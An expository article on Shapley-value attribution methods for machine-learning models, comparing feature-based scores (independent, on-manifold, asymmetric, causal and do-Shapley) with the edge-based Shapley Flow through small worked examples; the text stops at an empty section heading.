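# Shapley values for the edges of a causal graph: methods, axioms and comparison with feature importance

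## What are Shapley values, feature attributions and causal graphs?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group earns together among its members. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a contribution to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve jointly. Machine learning researchers later used the rule to explain the predictions of models. They treat the model's input variables, called features, as the players and the prediction as the earnings. Each resulting score, called an attribution, is the part of a change in the model's output that is credited to a particular feature.

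Most explanations of this kind treat features as separate players, although in real data some features cause others. For example, age affects blood pressure, so if a model predicts survival from both, a change in age can affect the prediction directly and through blood pressure. We can draw these causes as a graph, with an arrow from age to blood pressure and an arrow from each to the prediction, and then assign credit to the arrows. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) introduced a method of the same name that does this. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) presents the recursive Shapley value, which passes credit down the graph from the first causes. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DAG-SHAP, which scores the arrows and then adds up the scores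 of those that leave each feature. The three methods can give different results for the same model and graph.

### The change to be explained

Suppose a model f gives the prediction f(x) for an input x. Explaining this prediction requires something to compare it with, so attribution methods use a second input x′. The input x is called the foreground and x′ the background, and the methods explain the difference f(x) − f(x′). Wang and colleagues suggest that in a medical setting, the background might hold values typical for a disease. The choice of background affects which features may need credit. For a patient aged 70, age may need credit if the background patient is 40, but there is no age difference to credit if the background patient is also 70.

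Often no single background is the obvious choice, so people use a distribution of backgrounds, such as the training data. The target is then f(x) − E[f(x′)], the prediction minus the average prediction over the backgrounds. The average prediction generally differs from the prediction at the average background. For example, if a model multiplies two inputs and the backgrounds (0, 0) and (2, 2) are equally likely, its average output is 2, but its output at the average background (1, 1) is 1.

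*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a local feature attribution as a list of scores, one per feature, for an individual prediction. The attributions are additive if they sum to a specified total, which here is the difference above. Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the Shapley version its usual name, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

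An additive explanation of one prediction differs from a list of average effects. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack from body-mass index and sleep. The background person has an index of 25 and sleeps seven hours; the foreground person has an index of 30 and sleeps five. Suppose each extra point of the index raises the risk by 1 percentage point on average, and each lost hour of sleep raises it by 2. The average effects then add up to 9 points. But a high index and short sleep may reinforce each other, so that the foreground person's predicted risk is 11 points higher than the background person's. An attribution has to divide all 11 points between the two features (say, 6.5 to the index and 4.5 to sleep), including the part that neither feature produces alone.

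### From single removals to the Shapley formula

Scoring a feature by setting it back to its background value and measuring how far the prediction falls can miss features that matter. Wang and colleagues show this with a model that computes the logical OR of two inputs, so its output is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The background is (0, 0) and the foreground is (1, 1), so the output goes from 0 to 1. If either input alone is set back to 0, the output is still 1 because the other input is enough. Both features therefore score zero, and the scores don't account for the change in output.

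If we start from the background instead, switching on either input alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so each feature scores 1 and the total is 2, twice the actual change. Both tests fail because the effect of one input depends on the state of the other, and a one-at-a-time test measures that effect in only one state.

In cooperative game theory, a game of the kind needed here consists of a finite set N of n players and a value function v. Any subset S of the players is a coalition, and v assigns it a number v(S), called its worth. The worth of the empty coalition, v(∅), may differ from zero. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain i is the change in worth when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

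Now let the players join one after another until everyone is in. The Shapley value of player i is i's marginal contribution on joining, averaged over all n! orders in which this can happen:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ_π [ v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π)) ]

where π runs over the orders and Pᵢ(π) is the set of players who come before i in the order π. Many orders place the same set in front of i, and collecting them gives an equivalent formula over coalitions:

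φᵢ(v) = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with S running over all coalitions without i, and |S| for the number of players in S. The weight is just a count. The members of S can arrive in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining players in (n − |S| − 1)! ways after.

The OR model's two inputs can be added in two orders. In each order, the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets credit of 1, and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2, and the two shares add up to the total change of 1. Singal and Michailidis take a larger example from the literature on blame. A lake's fish die out if at least ten of its 100 fishermen overfish, and all 100 do. No single fisherman could have saved the fish by holding back, so removing one fisherman at a time would assign blame to nobody. In a random order, though, the tenth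 fisherman to join makes the fish die out. Each fisherman is tenth with probability 1/100, so each has a Shapley value of 1/100.

### The four axioms

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable recipe among several. Shapley's theorem, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, presents, shows that four conditions leave no other choice. With additivity in its slightly stronger linear form, they are:

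- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole of what there is to divide.
- Symmetry: if i and j make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that lacks both, they get the same score.
- Dummy: a player whose marginal contribution is zero for every coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two games, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

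Shapley's own list was shorter, with three axioms according to Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. One of them, an efficiency condition, covers both ordinary efficiency and the rule that idle players get nothing. It says that if the worth of every coalition depends only on which members of some set T it contains, the players in T must share exactly v(T). Applied to all the players, this is ordinary efficiency. Adding an idle player to T doesn't change the total to be shared, so that player must get nothing.

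In the OR model, the axioms determine the scores without any averaging. The two inputs are interchangeable, so symmetry makes their scores equal, and efficiency makes the scores sum to 1, so each input gets 1/2. Without symmetry, other scores are possible, because a rule that always lets the first input join first, and so gives it the entire 1, satisfies the other three axioms. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses this freedom to bring causal order into feature scores. Serrano regards additivity, which is part of linearity, as the axiom with the least normative content, more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. Linearity is useful for explaining models because one can compute scores against each background separately and average them to explain f(x) − E[f(x′)].

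To apply Shapley values to a model, one must first define v(S). The simplest rule sets the features in S to their foreground values and the rest to their background values, then takes the model's output, averaged over backgrounds if there are several. Under this rule, v(N) = f(x) and v(∅) is the average background prediction, so by efficiency the Shapley values sum to the difference between the two. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed many other value functions, some of which use the causal structure of the data. Shapley's theorem determines the scores only once v has been chosen, so two people who accept all four axioms can still get different scores for the same prediction.

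### Causal graphs and interventions

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a set of nodes joined by arrows, called edges, in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. In a causal graph, the edges run from direct causes to their effects. A node's direct causes are its parents, and the nodes it directly affects are its children. A node without parents is a source, and a node without children is a sink. The graphs used for attribution have a single sink, the model's output.

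Wang and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, and the rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet. A model predicts from these four features whether the pavement is slippery. In their version, the output depends directly only on the sprinkler and the wetness, so the season has no edge to the output. Changing the season still changes the prediction through its effects on the rain and the sprinkler.

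In such a graph, an edge from a feature to the output is part of the model, so anyone who can run the model can test it. Edges between features need separate evidence because they are claims about the world outside the model.

The graph shows which variables affect which, and structural equations specify how. Each node that has parents gets an equation xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of j, uⱼ), where uⱼ stands for everything else that affects the node. Wang and colleagues draw uⱼ as a separate noise node, a source with a single edge to its feature. In their data on health and survival, a person's poverty index depends on age, race and sex, and the noise node represents all other influences. For a continuous feature, they fit a model that predicts the feature from its parents, and the noise is the observed value minus the predicted one. Pulse pressure is exactly systolic minus diastolic blood pressure, so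 noise has no effect on it.

The values of all sources, including noise, determine every other node through the equations. How to treat the noise is partly a matter of convention. Singal and Michailidis use the same noise draw in the background and the foreground and average over the draws, so only the ordinary sources change. To attribute part of the change to noise, one has to count it among the sources.

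An intervention, written do(X = c) in Pearl's notation, sets the variable X to the value c from outside. It replaces the equation for X with the constant c and leaves all the other equations unchanged. The effects of X respond to the intervention, but its causes do not. Conditioning on X = c instead keeps all the equations and considers only the cases in which X happened to equal c.

Conditioning and intervening give different results in an example that Sun and colleagues use. Let X1 and N2 be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let X2 = X1 + N2. If we observe X2 = 1.8, X1 must lie between 0.8 and 1, so its average rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Under do(X2 = 1.8), X1 keeps its original distribution and its average of 0.5, because forcing an effect does not change its cause. The two operations agree in the other direction. X1 is a source, so setting it to 0.2 and observing it at 0.2 both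 leave X2 uniform between 0.2 and 1.2. A value function that relies on conditioning can therefore attribute to X2 a shift in X1 that X2 could not have caused.

### The two-feature example

The same small graph, with fixed values instead of distributions, is enough to show how the methods differ. A model with features X1 and X2 outputs f = X1·X2 + X2. X1 is a cause of X2, with X2 = X1 + N2, where N2 is the noise node of X2. The graph has two sources, X1 and N2, and four edges: X1 → X2, N2 → X2, X1 → f and X2 → f.

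| Node | Background | Foreground |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 1 |
| N2 | 0 | 2 |
| X2 = X1 + N2 | 0 | 3 |
| f = X1·X2 + X2 | 0 | 6 |

The output rises by 6. Who gets the 6?

If we consider only the model, we can divide the change in output by changing the two inputs separately. With X1 at 1 and X2 still at 0, the output is 0. With X2 at 3 and X1 still at 0, it is 3. The other 3 appears only when both inputs have changed. Dividing the change in output by its sources, X1 and N2, gives different amounts. If X1 alone changes and X2 follows it, X2 becomes 1 and the output becomes 2. If N2 alone changes, X2 becomes 2 and the output is again 2. The remaining 2 appears only when both sources change. X2 could be given credit because every term of the model contains it, but one of its three units came from X1 and the other two from N2, which is not an input of the model.

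X1 affects the output by two routes, and a single score for X1 merges them. Wang and colleagues treat each edge as a channel that carries the current value of one node to the next. Removing an edge blocks the channel, so the receiving node keeps using the old background value. Once N2 has changed and its effect has reached the output, f is 2. If only the edge X1 → f is then opened, the model uses X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, and the output is 4. If only X1 → X2 is opened and the new X2 passes on to the model, the model uses X1 = 0 and X2 = 3, and the output is 3. With both open, the output is 6. The direct route adds 2 by itself and the route through X2 adds 1, but together they add 4. The two edges can therefore be treated as players that divide a joint gain, like the two inputs of the OR model.

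## What do feature scores miss when one feature causes another?

Most explanation methods that use causal knowledge still give one score to each feature. They average marginal contributions over orderings of the features, as the Shapley formula does, and differ mainly in the value function. A model needs a value for every input, so when only some features have their foreground values, the method has to fill in the rest. If one feature causes another, the scores can depend heavily on how the method fills in these values.

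### Four feature-based methods

Let x_S stand for the foreground values of the features in a coalition S, and "rest" for the features outside S. Independent SHAP fills in the absent features from the background, whatever values the present features have:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′_rest) ]

where X′ is a background input. On-manifold SHAP fills them in from their distribution given the present features:

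v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

The "manifold" is the set of inputs that can occur in the data. If S contains only age, and the age is 70, on-manifold SHAP draws blood pressure values from 70-year-olds, while independent SHAP draws them from the whole background population.

The asymmetric Shapley value (ASV) uses the on-manifold value function but changes which orders count. Frye and colleagues replace the equal weights 1/n! with weights w(π) that add up to 1:

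φᵢ = Σ_π w(π) · [ v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π)) ]

Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom because it forces an equal split between features that carry the same information. If X1 completely determines X2, a user may want X1 to get all the credit. To favour root causes, the method gives weight only to feature orders in which every known cause comes before its effects. Putting effects before causes instead favours the most immediate causes.

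Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and put the causal knowledge into the value function:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

An intervention sets the present features. The results are ordinary Shapley values for this value function, so all four axioms hold, including symmetry.

### Scores for the two-feature example

In the two-feature example (X2 = X1 + N2 and f = X1·X2 + X2), the output is 0 when neither feature is present and 6 when both are. The methods can therefore differ only in the output they use when just one feature is present.

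With only X1 present, independent SHAP leaves X2 at 0, so the output is 0. In ASV and the causal Shapley value, X2 follows X1 and becomes 1, so the output is 2. With only X2 present, X1 stays at 0 and the output is 3, both in independent SHAP and under an intervention. ASV doesn't use this output because it never adds X2 before X1.

| Method | Credit to (X1, X2) if X1 comes first | Credit to (X1, X2) if X2 comes first | Score |
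|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SHAP | (0, 6) | (3, 3) | (1.5, 4.5) |
| ASV | (2, 4) | not used | (2, 4) |
| Causal Shapley value | (2, 4) | (3, 3) | (2.5, 3.5) |

Independent SHAP measures how the program's formula uses its two inputs, which is what an engineer looking for a bug would want to know. It gives X1 no credit for helping to produce X2.

ASV measures how much X1 changes the output by itself, and then how much X2 adds. X1 alone brings X2 to 1 and the output to 2. X2 then goes from 1 to 3, which adds 4 to the output. Of those 4 units, 2 require both X1 and N2 to change, and the fixed order gives that whole gain to X2.

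The causal Shapley value suits someone who could intervene on either feature and has no reason to start with one rather than the other. It averages each intervention's effect over both orders.

On-manifold SHAP scores can't be computed in this example because they require a joint distribution of the features. They depend on the average output among cases with X2 = 3, and therefore on how often X1 is 0 or 1 in those cases, but the only background input has X2 = 0.

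### True to the model or true to the data?

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example with two features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model, f = X1, uses only one of them. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two features.

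In on-manifold SHAP, knowing either copy fixes the output at 1, since anyone who knows X2 also knows X1. The copy added first gets 1/2 and the other gets nothing, so on average each gets 1/4, half of the total. In independent SHAP, setting X2 doesn't change the distribution of X1, so the average output stays at 1/2, and X1 gets the entire 1/2 while X2 gets zero.

Researchers who prefer the independent answer want explanations that are "true to the model", while their opponents want explanations that are "true to the data". Janzing and colleagues defend the first position with a causal argument. They distinguish a real feature, such as a person's age, from the number that someone enters into the program. The entered numbers cause the output, and changing one doesn't change the others, even if the real features depend on each other. Intervening on some inputs therefore leaves the rest with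 their usual joint distribution, which is the distribution that independent SHAP uses in its value function. Lundberg and Lee had treated this value function as an approximation to the on-manifold one, but Janzing and colleagues consider it the right target. Because of this argument, some software and papers call independent SHAP "interventional".

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) adds that on-manifold scores are very sensitive to sparse data. Suppose every person in a data set has a different income. If we estimate the on-manifold value function directly from the data, conditioning on a person's income leaves only that person, so income alone seems to account for the entire prediction. If every feature has a different value for each person, all features get equal scores, whatever the model computes.

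Those on the data side mainly argue that independent SHAP runs the model on impossible inputs. In the census data that Frye and colleagues use, it can combine the marital status "never married" from one person with the relationship "husband" from another. No such person appears in the training data, so the model's output may be meaningless, but it still affects the scores. According to Heskes and colleagues, Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland also argued in 2019 that independent SHAP can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated.

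Defenders of on-manifold SHAP can also answer the objection that it credits features the model ignores. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) restates the dummy axiom so that a feature must get zero only if neither the model nor the data distribution depends on it. The distribution depends on the unread copy, so this axiom doesn't require the copy's score to be zero. The models f = X1 and f = X2 also give the same prediction for every input that can occur. On-manifold SHAP explains them identically, while independent SHAP gives opposite explanations.

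Those who want the scores to describe the model reply that the copies may not always stay equal. If someone corrupts the stored value of X1, the prediction changes, but corrupting X2 has no effect. The two models therefore give the same predictions only while the data are intact. For auditing or debugging software, this seems to me a good reason to prefer independent SHAP, provided that one checks how much the scores depend on impossible inputs.

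Neither value function is enough to answer a question about causes in the world, because whether the unread copy deserves credit depends on which copy, if either, causes the other, and neither function contains that information. If X1 causes X2, or a hidden third factor causes both, setting X2 does not change X1, and the causal Shapley value of X2 is zero. If X2 causes X1, setting X2 changes the number that the model reads, and X2 gets 1/4. ASV would then give X2 the entire 1/2, because X2 comes first in the causal order.

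Both older approaches remain in use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the on-manifold formulation as standard, while Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal SHAP* that popular SHAP software assumes independent features. Wang and colleagues reinterpret the dispute as a choice of boundary, meaning which part of the causal graph counts as the model.

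### What changes when the value function follows causes

An example from *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* separates the three value functions numerically. Age affects education and seniority, education affects seniority, and education and seniority affect whether a person has a high salary. All four variables are either 0 or 1, with these probabilities of being 1:

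- age: 0.25
- education: 0.25 + 0.5·age
- seniority: 0.1 + 0.25·age + 0.5·education
- salary: 0.1 + 0.5·education + 0.3·seniority

When the coalition contains only education, with the value 1, independent SHAP keeps the population's average seniority of 0.35, so the average probability of a high salary is 0.705. Intervening to set education to 1 raises average seniority to 0.6625 and the probability to 0.799. On-manifold SHAP gives 0.818, because educated people in this population are also older, and their age raises their seniority further. But giving someone a degree doesn't make them older, so the increase from 0.799 to 0.818 is not an effect of education.

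Heskes and colleagues use real data and a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., to compare the scores. They pick two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, when the temperature was about 13 °C. The model predicts 6,117 rentals for the first day and 6,241 for the second. Independent SHAP explains both predictions in almost the same way, based mainly on temperature. However, 13 °C is cold for October and warm for December. ASV puts most emphasis on the season, and the causal Shapley value credits both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find this last explanation the most natural, but say that user studies should test whether such explanations meet people's needs.

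They also raise a more technical objection to ASV. Suppose a model computes the exclusive OR of two independent binary features, X1 and X2, so its output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. Now add an edge of zero strength from X1 to X2, which doesn't change the data. ASV must put X1 first, and X1 alone gives no information about the output, so the scores jump to 0 for X1 and 1/2 for X2, while the causal Shapley values stay the same.

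A user may still want a fixed order. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and averaged the explanations over many people. They put age, sex, native country and race before all other features. Sex had a fairly small on-manifold score but the largest ASV, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses. An investigator concerned about discrimination may want a score that includes this indirect contribution, even if the model makes little direct use of sex.

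### The sprinkler graph

Wang and colleagues use Pearl's sprinkler graph to show that each feature-based method loses some information. In this graph, only the sprinkler and the wetness affect the prediction directly.

Suppose each variable is the sum of its direct causes. If the season goes from 0 to 1, rain and sprinkler each go from 0 to 1, wetness goes from 0 to 2, and the output, which is sprinkler plus wetness, goes from 0 to 3.

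| Feature | Independent SHAP | ASV | Causal Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 0 | 3 | 1.17 |
| Rain | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Sprinkler | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Wetness | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

Independent SHAP misses indirect effects. It gives the season and the rain no credit, although the change of season caused all the other changes. ASV misses direct effects. Once the season has changed, the other three features change with it, so adding them makes no further difference and they get zero, even though turning off the sprinkler would change the prediction. These zero scores depend on the season determining everything else. In the two-feature example, X2 still gets 4 of the 6 units under ASV because N2 also affects it.

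The causal Shapley value gives every feature some credit, but features on the same path have to share it. Three paths lead from the season to the output, and each carries one unit:

- season → sprinkler → output
- season → sprinkler → wetness → output
- season → rain → wetness → output

Setting any one feature on a path is enough to produce that path's unit, so the features on the path share it equally. The season gets 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 1.17.

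The shares therefore depend on how many intermediate steps we list. If we leave out wetness and let the model calculate it internally from rain and sprinkler, the predictions stay the same, but the season's score rises to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. Wang and colleagues object that a feature can seem less important just because the graph includes more of its effects.

### Explaining the outcome instead of the prediction

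All the scores so far explain the output of a model that we can run. In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) want to explain real outcomes, such as how sales calls, discounts, reported bugs and other factors contribute to keeping a video streaming company's customers. The company can't set all these factors to arbitrary values and observe the result, as it could with a model's inputs, so it has to estimate their effects from data and a causal graph.

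Their do-Shapley value uses the value function

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

where Y is the real outcome. If Y is the output of a model, this is the same as the causal Shapley value, so the two-feature example again gives (2.5, 3.5). For real outcomes the two can differ. A model might predict rain from umbrella sales. The sales figure then has a causal Shapley value, because changing it changes the prediction, but its do-Shapley value is zero, because umbrellas don't cause rain.

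Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions. The scores must add up to the expected outcome when all features are set, taking the average outcome as zero. A feature that never affects the outcome must get zero, and features with the same effects in every context must get the same score. The sum of the scores in any coalition must also approximate the effect of setting that coalition, using a weighted least-squares fit. Unlike Shapley's theorem, this result doesn't take the value function as given, because its conditions are stated in terms of interventions. Someone who wants to explain associations therefore has no reason to accept them.

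In simulations, Jung and colleagues compared estimated feature rankings with the true do-Shapley ranking. For three types of graph, their best estimator had rank correlations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 with the true ranking, while on-manifold scores had −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. This shows that on-manifold scores can be a poor substitute for causal ones. Because the do-Shapley ranking was the standard, it doesn't show that on-manifold scores are unsuitable for their intended purpose.

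Even exact do-Shapley values don't fully explain a single outcome. They add up to the difference between the expected outcome given its feature values and the overall average, but the actual outcome usually differs from the expected one. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* proves that one can attribute the remaining gap to noise if the noise is additive and no hidden factor affects both the features and the outcome. In its analysis of hourly bike rentals, noise was the second most important contributor, after the hour of the day.

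### Recent feature-based methods

The same work also offers another way to estimate do-Shapley values. Jung and colleagues' approach needs a statistical formula, called an estimand, for each coalition, and fitted models for the terms in each formula. The estimand-agnostic approach trains one causal model of all the variables and uses it to simulate every intervention, which makes larger graphs practical. It still requires a known graph and doesn't change the definition of the scores.

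Ng and colleagues try to do without a known graph. Their method, Causal SHAP, first runs the PC algorithm, which starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes edges between variables that are independent given others. The PC algorithm then works out the directions of as many remaining edges as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each edge. To get a feature's total effect on the outcome, Causal SHAP multiplies the strengths along each path and adds up the results. It then multiplies each feature's causal Shapley value by that feature's share of the total effects, and rescales all the scores so that they sum correctly.

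For instance, if the shares in the two-feature example were 0.4 and 0.6, the scores (2.5, 3.5) would become (1, 2.1), and rescaling them to a total of 6 would give about (1.9, 4.1). These scores are hard to interpret because the value function already includes the causal effects, so the weights count them a second time. By Shapley's theorem, only one set of scores satisfies all four axioms for a given value function, so scores that differ from it must break at least one. Here, two features with identical marginal contributions can get different scores if their weights differ.

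*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) studies cases in which the outcome causes the features, as is common in medical diagnosis. In its example, a doctor measures blood glucose to test a patient for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes raises glucose by 40 units on average, and each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes if the patient ate nothing, but we would expect the same reading from a healthy person who had eaten 100 grams of carbohydrate.

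For a given glucose reading, more carbohydrate therefore makes diabetes less likely, and on-manifold Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score. Yet breakfast and diabetes are independent in this example. Carbohydrate intake is a suppressor variable: it helps prediction only by accounting for variation in another feature. To remove its score, Martin and Haufe observe the feature they are scoring but intervene on the features in the coalition:

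E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(X_S) ] − E[ Y | do(X_S) ]

Once an intervention has set the glucose level, the level no longer carries information about diabetes, even when combined with carbohydrate intake, so the carbohydrate score is zero. When glucose is the scored feature, knowing carbohydrate intake still makes the glucose reading more informative, and glucose gets the credit for this.

The other causal methods give different results here. Do-Shapley gives both features zero because neither causes diabetes, while the causal Shapley value of carbohydrate is negative because the model uses it. That negative score describes the model correctly and would mislead only someone who took it as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. The drawback of cc-Shapley is that it treats the scored feature differently from all the others, so there is no single value function for the whole game. Martin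 and Haufe note that cc-Shapley loses symmetry and that its scores generally don't add up to the total change.

### What one score per feature leaves out

Suppose a method gives the scores (a, b) in the two-feature example. Consider a second system in which X1 and X2 are independent, with no edge between them. X1 again goes from 0 to 1 and X2 from 0 to 3, and the model's output is a·X1 + (b/3)·X2. The effects add up, so independent SHAP, on-manifold SHAP, ASV and the causal Shapley value all give (a, b). Whichever value function we choose, we can't tell from the two scores whether X1 acted partly through X2.

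This matters if someone can break a link. If something prevented X1 from affecting X2 in the original example, X2 would reach only 2, and the output would be 4 instead of 6. The second system has no such link, so its output would stay at 6.

Heskes and colleagues recover part of this information by splitting each score into a direct and an indirect effect. In the two-feature example, the causal Shapley value of X1 consists of 1.5 from its direct effect on the output and 1 from its effect through X2. But the split doesn't divide the indirect effect among several intermediate features. In the sprinkler graph, the season's score of 1.17 is entirely indirect, with 0.83 passing through the sprinkler and 0.33 through the rain. X2's score of 3.5 in the two-feature example also doesn't show how much of the change in X2 came from X1 and how much from N2.

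*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the missing route changes which feature seems responsible. A bank rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Her credit score played no part, because the bank never looked at it, but SHAP tends to divide the responsibility about equally between gender and credit. If the baseline is a man with good credit, changing either feature alone leads to rejection, so this is the OR model again, and each feature gets 1/2. Another bank might check credit first and consider gender only if the credit is good. It would make the same decision about every applicant, and the SHAP scores would be the same, but it would have rejected Alice because of her credit.

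## How does Shapley Flow assign credit to an edge?

Shapley Flow assigns credit to edges, so it separates the routes that a single feature score combines. It switches the causal graph from background to foreground values one edge at a time, measures how the output changes, and averages the changes over many orders. This is close to the Shapley formula, except that an edge may have to pass on values several times because the node at its start can change more than once.

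### Edges as channels

Wang and colleagues describe edges as channels. When an edge is removed, its target still uses the source's background value. Shapley Flow applies this rule to every edge in the graph, while independent SHAP handles absent inputs the same way but only for edges that enter the model.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), which measures what each variable adds to the influence it inherits from its causes, writes out the bookkeeping in full. Every node has one memory slot for each of its parents, and at the start all slots hold background values. A history h is an ordered list of edge updates. After history h, the value of node i is

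x̃ᵢ(h) = fᵢ( mᵢ₁(h), mᵢ₂(h), … )

where fᵢ is the node's structural equation and mᵢⱼ(h) is the value in the slot for its j-th parent. Updating the edge from node k to node i overwrites one slot. If k is a source, the slot receives k's foreground value, and otherwise it receives k's current value, x̃ₖ(h). All other slots stay as they were.

Two children of the same node can therefore use different values of it. In the two-feature example (X2 = X1 + N2 and f = X1·X2 + X2, with X1 going from 0 to 1 and N2 from 0 to 2), updating only the edge X1 → f means that the model uses X1 = 1 while the equation for X2 still uses X1 = 0.

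Let ν(h) be the model's output after history h, so ν of the empty history is the background prediction. In an ordinary cooperative game, a coalition's worth depends only on its members. Here, ν also depends on the order in which the edges are updated. If we update X1 → X2 and then X2 → f, X2 rises to 1 and passes on this new value, so the output becomes 1. In the opposite order, X2 passes on its old value of 0 before it changes, so the output stays at 0.

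### The depth-first algorithm

Shapley Flow doesn't use every possible history. It uses those that arise from depth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that follows one path to its end before it turns back to try another. One run works as follows:

1. Add a new node that points to all the sources, so that the choice of which source to change first is also part of the order.
2. On reaching a node, put its outgoing edges in random order.
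3. Follow the first of these edges and update its target. Continue from the target in the same way until the path reaches the model's output.
4. Measure how much the output has changed since the previous path was completed, and credit this whole change to every edge on the path just followed.
5. Go back to the most recent node that still has an unused outgoing edge, and carry on from there until no edges are left.

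The final scores are averages over all possible runs or, in larger graphs, over a random sample of them. Every node has reached its foreground value by the end of a run, so the changes credited to the paths in that run add up to f(x) − f(x′).

In symbols, let Π be the set of orders in which depth-first search can find the paths from the sources to the output. The score of a path p is

φ̃(p) = (1/|Π|) · Σ_π [ ν(paths up to and including p) − ν(paths before p) ]

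where π runs over the orders in Π, and ν applies to the edge updates that make up the listed paths. The score of an edge e is the sum over all paths that contain it:

φ(e) = Σ_{p contains e} φ̃(p)

The path formula is the Shapley formula with paths as the players, restricted to the orders that depth-first search can produce. Depth-first search explores everything beyond a node before going elsewhere, so paths with a common beginning stay next to each other. The two-feature example has three paths and six possible orders, but depth-first search produces only four because it never puts the path from N2 between the two paths from X1.

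This restriction keeps the scores consistent when people look at the same system in more or less detail. Someone who asks only how much of the change came from X1 and how much from N2 would change X1 once and let all its effects reach the output before changing N2. An order in which N2 changes partway through X1's effects has no counterpart in this simpler account. If such orders counted, the scores of X1's two edges might not add up to X1's total score. One of the axioms behind Shapley Flow rules out that mismatch.

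A run also needs a background and a foreground value for every source, including the noise nodes. The noise of a continuous feature is its prediction error. For a categorical feature, Wang and colleagues treat the noise as a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a person's other features imply a 30% chance that a yes-or-no feature is "no". A noise value below 0.3 then produces "no", and a higher one produces "yes". If the observed answer is "no", we can't tell which value below 0.3 occurred, so Wang and colleagues draw several and average the resulting scores.

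### Four runs of the two-feature example

The example has two sources, and X1 has two outgoing edges, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 runs. The table gives the change in output credited to each path.

| Run | X1 → f | X1 → X2 → f | N2 → X2 → f |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 before N2, direct edge first | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| X1 before N2, edge to X2 first | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| N2 before X1, direct edge first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| N2 before X1, edge to X2 first | 3 | 1 | 2 |
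| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the run shown in the top row, the model first receives the value 1 for X1. X2 is still 0, so the output doesn't change. The search then follows the edge from X1 to X2, which raises X2 to 1 and the output to 2. Finally, it starts from N2, which raises X2 to 3 and the output to 6, so this path gets a credit of 4. The edge X2 → f occurs twice in this run, passing on the value 1 the first time and 3 the second.

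When N2 comes first and X1's edge to X2 comes before its direct edge, the path from N2 raises both X2 and the output to 2. X1 → X2 then raises X2 to 3, but the model still uses X1 = 0, so the output rises by only 1. The direct edge comes last and adds 3. The direct edge's credit goes from 0 to 3 between these two runs because its effect on the output equals the value of X2 at that moment.

Adding up the average path scores gives the edge scores:

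| Edge | Paths that contain it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X1 → f | X1 → f | 1.5 |
| X1 → X2 | X1 → X2 → f | 1.5 |
| N2 → X2 | N2 → X2 → f | 3 |
| X2 → f | X1 → X2 → f and N2 → X2 → f | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 |

The feature-based methods give X1 between 1.5 and 2.5 units. Shapley Flow gives X1's two edges 3 units in total, half of which passes through X2. It also splits the 4.5 units that enter the model through X2 into 1.5 from X1 and 3 from N2.

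### Boundaries and cuts

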